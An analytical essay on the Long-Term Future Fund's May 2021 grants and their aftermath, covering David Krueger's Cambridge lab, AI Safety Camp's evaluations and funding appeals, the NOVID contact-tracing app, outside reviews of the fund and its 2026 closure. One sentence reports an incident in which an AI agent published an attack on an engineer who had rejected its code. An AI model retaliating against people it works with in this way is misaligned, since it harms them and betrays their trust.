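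Gleave thought CHAI at Berkeley was the only academic laboratory with enough people working on technical AI safety to sustain itself. Many students who cared about safety ended up in groups that worked on something else. Gleave had advised applicants to give more weight to the quality of a doctoral programme than to the freedom to work on topics they thought important, and he hoped there would be more safety laboratories so that applicants would not have to choose. He estimated that graduates of such a laboratory would save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading the literature and clarifying their ideas. Ten graduates would save five to ten years in total if they went on to work on safety.

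Gleave saw a larger but less certain benefit in recruitment. A large share of the people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, so the field was missing most of the world's AI researchers. A professor at a leading university could recruit students who had barely heard of AI safety, and might also influence senior colleagues. This benefit depends heavily on the university. Gleave thought that most of the best academic AI research came from about twenty institutions, and he did not want to fund laboratories indiscriminately. Cambridge met his standard, though he would have been even more excited about Stanford or MIT.

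Krueger's new department had only about two graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for each student, spread across many small machines. A current student told Gleave that the shortage wasted time and limited which experiments people could run. As with Elders, timing also ruled out other funding. Krueger had received his job offer after many funding deadlines, so the students applying to him that year could not get most scholarships.

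Gleave's main worry was that the money came without restrictions, so Krueger might spend it on a student whom the fund would have rejected. But Krueger needed to make quick offers to students who had deadlines from other universities, and he had a strong reason to choose well because he would work with them for years. He was also probably a better judge of his own applicants than a part-time fund manager. That argument is more convincing for students' ability than for their priorities, since a professor may want a brilliant student whose interests lie elsewhere. However, Gleave had looked through a list of prospective students and found several who seemed strong.

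Gleave also thought that supervisors might soon stop being scarce, which would make one more laboratory matter much less. More senior safety researchers were graduating, many of them wanted faculty jobs, and growth in the number of doctoral candidates seemed to be slowing. He concluded that the grant "(barely)" cleared the bar on its short-term impact alone, before the supply of mentors caught up with the supply of students. That made it a fairly safe choice, because it did not depend on the more speculative benefits.

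The group became the Krueger AI Safety Lab. Thomas Bush and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts both write on their personal pages that they worked there as research assistants before starting doctorates at Oxford. This is the kind of training Gleave hoped for, although two people who chose to mention the laboratory cannot represent all its former members. The LTFF should not get much of the credit for the group's output, since the SFF award that followed was five times as large.

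Krueger has since left his Cambridge post. According to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, he is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and keeps a link with Cambridge through its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His research covers how alignment fails, how AI systems manipulate people and how they learn and generalise. According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment, in 2025. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that, according to Common Dreams, educates the public about the risks of AI. His 2026 commentary *Rogue AI is already here* describes incidents such as an AI agent publishing an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code.

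The move weakens part of the original case for the grant. Gleave had valued a permanent safety presence at a top university, but a laboratory built around one professor can lose much of its local influence when that professor leaves. The students still keep their training, and Krueger can recruit new students in Montreal.

### Stanford and the value of a second opinion

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran research fellowships, discussion groups and a course on preventing human extinction, received $60,000. Open Philanthropy already funded SERI and wanted it to have other funders too. Gooen saw that adding the LTFF would achieve little if it simply trusted Open Philanthropy's choice. A second funder protects a project from the first funder's mistakes only if it judges the project separately. He asked a few people close to the Stanford community, who gave glowing reviews.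 This check was separate from Open Philanthropy's but not a demanding one, because people close to a programme usually like it.

SERI's name soon appeared on a much larger programme, SERI MATS, later known as MATS. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a June 2022 grant of $316,000 to the programme, which paired promising alignment researchers with mentors for eight weeks. Bush was one of its scholars, and MATS's *David Krueger* lists Krueger as a mentor. The 2021 grant may have helped SERI to grow, but the managers gave it for stipends, small research grants, a conference and courses, so there is little basis for counting MATS among its results.

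### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp put newcomers into small teams that worked on a research project for a few weeks or months. The fund gave it $85,000 for one virtual and one physical camp. Reber planned to build the demonstration of Cohen's cautious agent there.

Habryka described the LTFF as the camp's "most central and reliable funder", but he had long been unsure about the camp. In 2019 he worried about conflict between participants at long residential events. When the camp applied again, he said he was more uncertain about it than about any other grant he was recommending. Every participant at the second camp had helped produce something, such as a paper or code, but he could find no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the results. He suspected that participants were not getting enough mentoring.

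In 2021 he looked more closely, surveying some past participants and speaking to alumni who had gone on to do promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed any serious harm. As far as he could tell, everyone he contacted thought the camp had been at worst slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. He also came to believe that newcomers badly wanted events like this and had few others to choose from, so the camp was not crowding out something better.

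The survey is good evidence that the camp was not wasting people's time, but much weaker evidence that it produced good research. EA Funds did not publish the questions, the number of people asked or the number who replied. Alumni who are doing promising work are likely to think well of the camp, but they might have succeeded without it, and people who left the field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it. Habryka funded the camp even though he found that the problem with mentoring had barely improved. The participants' satisfaction could not settle his doubts about mentoring, since a beginner who has never had an experienced mentor may not know what is missing.

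The camp's finances became much worse after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some of its grants had come from FTX money, and AI Safety Camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to return the money. In June 2023 it froze a year of salary for three staff. One of them left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the next camp as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on stipends for participants.

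In January 2024 the organisers of AI Safety Camp appealed to the public for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024). They reported that 130 people were taking part in 26 projects and that there would be no tenth camp without new money. One private donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000, but the organisers needed $28,000 for even a minimal programme.

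Habryka responded to the appeal by explaining why he had recommended against funding a later camp. The organisers had started to rely on "research leads", who each proposed a project and led a team working on it. Habryka was unexcited by almost all of the leads and their ideas, and thought they were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked but decided there were too few. He still felt good about the fund's earlier grants.

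He had had much the same worry about mentoring since 2019. Linsefors replied that well-known mentors were scarce and that the camp was meant to work without them. Leads had to write a plan and take an active part in the project, which made up for some of their inexperience. She later pointed out that Habryka had changed his mind just as money for AI safety became scarce. Her point has some merit, since the LTFF raised its standards at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. But Habryka objected to the quality of the projects, and a tighter budget does not explain why he thought they had got worse.

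Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason not to fund the camp. He noted that all but two of the papers the camp listed were from 2021 or earlier, and that MATS was now more prestigious and probably attracted the best applicants. Linsefors answered that most of the camp's value lay in what participants learned and did afterwards. She also argued that the camp would be redundant only if MATS selected people perfectly, and some of the camp's participants had later got into MATS. Her second point is strong. Her first is reasonable, but it means that judging the camp requires following its alumni.

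The camp had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Holton and Yagudin published it in January 2024, using 24 survey responses and the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all virtual. Of the 101, 21 published their first work on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. The assessment therefore estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

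The cost range is narrower than the evidence justifies. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and their most optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the cost per new researcher were $6,000 and $60,000. They also gave a much lower conversion rate of 1.6 per cent, which counts only the four survey respondents who called the camp pivotal and assumes that it converted nobody else. At that rate, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500. The rate is surely too low, because most past participants never answered the survey. But the eight people in the main estimate only "plausibly" changed course, and some of them might have entered the field anyway.

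The assessment was also not fully independent. The camp paid for it, Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, and the organisers could comment on a draft. Holton and Yagudin disclosed all this and acknowledged that they could not measure the quality of anyone's research. Still, their work is better evidence than Habryka's survey, because they looked up what participants had done instead of relying only on what participants said. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, but he found several clear examples. One was Lucius Bushnaq, who became a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He has written that without the camp he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and perhaps not at all.

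The camp continued after its first funding appeal. Ellen reports in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that it raised $65,500 on the crowdfunding site Manifund for its tenth edition, plus $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 through SFF. That edition ran from January to April 2025 and attracted 405 applications for 32 projects. Despite this demand, by January 2025 the organisers were again warning that they might have to stop. When they published this second appeal, the camp had raised $6,000 and needed $15,000 by 1 February. It eventually raised $45,115, enough to pay two organisers modestly but far short of the $300,000 that would have covered stipends for everyone.

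By then even Ellen accepted that the camp was no longer the only programme of its kind, and that the field now needed salaries and managers more than training. Part of his argument for keeping the camp going was that rebuilding it later would cost more. Linsefors stepped back from organising, mainly because she was tired of it.

The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026. Meanwhile, AI Safety Camp was trying to raise up to $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth, with SFF matching donations until 31 March. The organisers also planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously before accepting their projects, which would partly address Habryka's objection.

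## How the round was received and what the fund changed

The forum post announcing the grants drew 17 comments, most friendly. One commenter found many of the projects exciting and none clearly a mistake, and asked about Strohl's grant. Another looked forward to reading how the expansion had gone. The managers had no plans to write about that, but Bergal wrote about it two years later.

Gooen had wondered whether Naomi Nederlof's summer research programme could find enough promising students at Swiss universities who would not go to a more competitive programme elsewhere. A commenter noted that the programme also took Swiss students from abroad and, apparently, people from other European countries. The reply was that the organisers had widened it after the grant decision because demand was higher than expected. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund later paid another $11,094 for four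 extra students referred by other programmes that were full. That mostly answers Gooen's worry about numbers, but Bergal was still unsure how good the programme was.

### Po-Shen Loh's pandemic app

Commenters questioned the $100,000 grant for NOVID, Loh's app, more than any other. Ordinary contact tracing warns people after they have been near an infected person, when they may already have caught the disease. Loh's paper *Flipping the Perspective in Contact Tracing* (2020) proposes also warning people further away in the network of contacts, while they can still avoid infection.

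Phones running NOVID detected one another by Bluetooth and gradually mapped who had spent time near whom, using random identifiers instead of names. When a user reported a positive test, the app showed everyone up to 12 steps away how distant the case was. A distance of 1 meant direct contact. MIT Solve's *NOVID* explains that a distance of 3 meant the user was linked to the infected person through two other people. Loh expected people to act on such warnings out of self-interest, whereas in ordinary contact tracing people are mostly asked to stay at home for the sake of others.

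The app's weakness is that it can only follow a chain of people who all use it. If one person in ten has the app, scattered at random through a city, the chance that the other three people in a chain have it too, so that a user can learn of a case three steps away, is one in a thousand. If nine people in ten have it, the chance is 73 per cent. NOVID therefore made most sense in close communities, and the App Store listing, Expii's *NOVID*, names several universities among the places it was designed for. Georgia Tech's *Reimagining Contact Tracing* puts the number of users at more than 100,000, which is respectable for a small team but only about one for every 3,300 people in the United States.

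Gooen was very sceptical at first, because most COVID-19 projects seemed to him either hard to carry out or irrelevant to the long-term future. He changed his mind mainly because the managers asked several researchers they trusted, some in biosecurity, and most were mildly or highly positive. He also thought a trial during COVID-19 could show whether the method would work in a later pandemic, and that Loh's team would gain skills and contacts it could use again.

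He also had substantial doubts. An app like this might not help against the kind of pandemic that could threaten human survival. It asked for more permissions than the contact-tracing systems from Apple and Google, and a small, young team would probably need the trust of governments to get enough users. Gooen tried it in Berkeley for about three weeks and saw no cases, which he attributed to staying at home and having few other users nearby. With so few users, the absence of cases in the app does not show that infection is rare in the area.

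Gooen compared NOVID to a technology start-up with a small chance of great success, and thought it looked better than many start-ups that later did very well. The comparison is fair, except that start-up investors usually have time for a second attempt, while NOVID needed an active pandemic to show that it worked.

One commenter thought the app was clever but objected that the United States seemed to be most of the way to herd immunity, so there might soon be too few infections for NOVID to demonstrate anything. A manager replied that the fund had told Loh of its decision in late March or early April, when the disease was much more widespread, and had seen the grant as a "last chance to trial this idea".

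The manager stood by the decision but was less excited about it in hindsight, even though the pandemic had gone roughly as the manager had expected. If a sharp fall in cases was about the middle of the manager's expectations, the value of a trial depended heavily on the pandemic going worse than that. Another reply suggested that new strains might emerge or that other countries might use the app. Infections in the United States surged again that summer with the Delta variant, so the commenter was too pessimistic about the chance of a trial, but the app would still have needed many more users.

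About seven months after the writeup, someone asked whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had ever supported NOVID and guessed that it had not. Some of SFF's money probably did reach NOVID indirectly. SFF's award was for the general support of Loh's company, Expii, which published the app and, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Loh taught, initially paid for it.

### Standards, salaries and earning to give

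Donors had raised a more general worry in March, when Bergal asked them for money and the fund was about to spend three to four times as much as in any of its last five rounds. A forum user called jackmalde asked why the new team and process might have lowered standards, and why Bergal thought they had not.

Bergal answered that new people and a new process could raise or lower standards, and that she had no particular reason to expect them to fall. She had followed all the grants closely and had sometimes asked the former managers for advice. She added that the average application was not much better than before, but that the fund had more good ones to choose from because more people had applied.

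When jackmalde asked whether the larger requests were justified, she did not say whether applicants should get the higher salaries they wanted. The managers had been discussing the side effects of higher pay and hoped to have a more standard policy by the next round. They needed one because paying applicants whatever they ask for rewards those who ask for more.

In the same discussion, xccf argued that most rejected applicants should take ordinary jobs and donate. xccf estimated that the fund was rejecting about 80 per cent of applicants.

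The argument works for an extra hour's pay that someone can afford to donate in full. It is much weaker for a whole career, because people have to live on most of what they earn. For example, the fund might reject a $50,000 project because it values the work at only $40,000. If the applicant then takes a job at the same salary and donates $10,000, the donation is worth much less than the work would have been. The applicant may be unable to do the work without a grant, in which case the job may still be the best option. But the rejection alone does not show that earning money is a better use of the person's time than finding another funder.

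Bergal agreed that some people would probably do better by earning and donating, but could not tell from a single application who they were. The fund gave feedback only when a manager wanted to, so most applicants could not easily tell whether they were among them.

### What outsiders made of the fund

At Gooen's suggestion, Nuño Sempere looked into what earlier grantees had done with their money. His June 2021 study, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, not the May 2021 round. But it tests the same general approach of making many small, speculative grants, after allowing at least two years for results.

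Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 as follows:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---:|---:|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
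| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Sempere wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, a little lower than his table implies. If the six obscure grants all turned out well, the rate would be 74 per cent. Some of them quite possibly did, because when Sempere followed up on a few grantees, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

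The categories measure success against expectations, so a grant could do "as well as expected" without achieving much if the fund had expected little from it. One success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 afterwards, but Sempere could not tell whether they had produced any researchers or donors. He relied largely on the organiser's own account to assess a grant for a rationalist community centre in Moscow. He kept most of his individual judgments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so nobody else can check them.

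Sempere's most useful finding for a grantmaker is that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This supports the managers' habit of relying on track records, though Sempere recognised that doing so also favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have one.

The blogger Larks, who had reviewed AI safety charities every year since 2016, assessed the fund in December 2021. Larks calculated that the fund had granted about $4.96 million that year, with 66 per cent going to work relevant to AI and 85 per cent to grants that Larks would also have made. Larks saw no grants that looked significantly harmful. Larks liked the funding of individual research, but was generally sceptical of paying people to improve their skills and thought donors could choose large organisations for themselves.

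Larks had also seen the applications that narrowly missed the bar in the May round, and would have been happy to fund some of them. This is some of the best outside evidence that the fund had not lowered its standards, because if the managers had been approving almost anything, the applications they narrowly rejected should have looked worse.

The review was much more critical of the fund's openness. On 20 December the fund's website was missing about eight months of grants, 55 in all, worth about $3.5 million, and Larks could find no mention of the guest managers. Larks had privately received drafts that ordinary donors could not see. Larks thought anonymous grants made the problem worse because donors could not scrutinise them.

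Larks reported having many conflicts of interest, including some that could not be made public, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review. Larks also knew Bergal and Habryka reasonably well. The favourable judgments therefore deserve some caution, though the complaints about the website concerned plain facts.

When Larks asked the charities which other organisation they would most like to see funded, the LTFF was the clear favourite. Some may have named it because they hoped for grants, but Larks thought most were being honest. Larks wrote the final verdict in a simple letter-substitution code so that readers could make up their own minds first. In it, Larks reported donating to the LTFF that year and wanting it to have enough money that skilled researchers could rely on its grants for a career. That would have given them something closer to the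 security that Hubinger's "tenure" lacked.

### Faster growth and fewer explanations

The fund received $675,000 in additional funding from Tallinn, about two-thirds of the lowest amount it had asked for in its application to SFF. By the time of the July 2021 report, the managers had replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications and made public reports optional for grantees.

Bergal thought that rolling applications brought in good projects that other funders would have missed because of their deadlines or narrower interests. Rolling applications also increased the fund's workload. The fund made 34 grants in 2020. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

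The fund was accepting 30 per cent of applications, compared with 16 per cent in 2020. Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined. But the higher acceptance rate and the fund's decision to raise its bar at the end of 2022 make lower standards more plausible for this period than for May 2021.

The part-time managers struggled to keep up. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but some applicants waited much longer, and the average across the fund's history had reached 54 days. Managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks, as they had under fixed rounds, because each application now had its own deadline. Nobody had the formal authority to make a colleague work reliable hours. The collapse of FTX also brought more applicants and made each decision harder. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and apologised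 to the applicants affected.

Decision-making had also changed. By 2023 a single manager evaluated most applications, often with Bergal as a second reader. She described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This was a loss, because managers with different views could hardly correct one another if they rarely discussed the same grant.

Bergal also stopped requiring detailed writeups and moved to a database of grants. She hoped individual managers would still publish their reasoning, but later admitted this was obviously not going to happen without encouragement. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11 per cent of the money went to grants that the fund did not report publicly. Bergal preferred making more good grants to explaining them, and believed private grants gave the fund better opportunities.

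That may have been right for the grants themselves, but the old reports had let readers follow a project after it was funded. In its July 2021 report, the fund disclosed that David Reber had stopped working with Michael Cohen, and that it was making a second grant of $28,320 for James Bernardi to take over the same project.

Bergal still thought the fund had done a lot of good, and named seven grantees who stood out. Two of them had received grants of very different sizes in the May 2021 round, $200,000 for David Krueger and $5,280 for Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Another was Robert Miles, whom Sempere had also counted as a success. Because the list is a chair's own choice of highlights, it can't be used to judge how often the fund failed.

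### Money within a social circle

Rebecca Kagan, who had since left the fund, replied to Bergal with a more serious criticism. Managers had very little time, so they relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. This made it easy to fund people from effective altruism and the related rationalist community, but managers were much more likely to miss promising strangers. They also tended to fund individuals over ambitious new organisations, which took longer to evaluate. Kagan had left because of other duties, but she stayed away partly because she was sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision.

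Kagan was not one of the six managers in May 2021, but the description fits much of that round. Personal acquaintance and trusted references helped several applicants, even if the managers often had good reasons to believe them. Neither Larks nor Sempere could have detected the main loss, which is the good work that was never done because nobody on the fund knew the applicant.

Kagan wanted full-time managers, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was fairly confident that less expert managers would make worse grants. In her experience, weaker evaluators missed important considerations, and she ended up reading the whole application herself. But she conceded that a somewhat lower standard might be worth it if the fund could answer more people on time. They were partly discussing different problems, because more expertise can help a manager judge a proposal but may not make the manager more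 likely to know its author.

Bergal was by then leaving the chair, as EA Funds tried to separate itself from Open Philanthropy, where she worked. The LTFF continued with part-time managers until they closed it in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, the fund's last lead, explained that many other funders had entered AI safety and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He added that some of the grants he most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated for CEA and took disproportionate time.

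The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed this but said fees were the smaller issue, because in such a small field much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it. Kagan had made a similar complaint three years earlier.

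The other $0.9 million or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has the full-time staff that Kagan had asked for. It still accepts applications from individuals at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. Of the 27 grants from May 2021, 21 were within that range. However, the new fund would not support a project like NOVID because it covers biological risks only where they involve AI.

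The successor fund's team also plans to explain its grants more fully than the LTFF did in its later years. It intends to keep using EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all EA Funds' funds between 2017 and 2025. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the team also promises quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026. These will include private grants in the totals and explain a representative selection of the public ones, whereas the May 2021 report explained every grant. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, it is waiting for more evidence before extending that judgment to a fund with new managers and a different remit.
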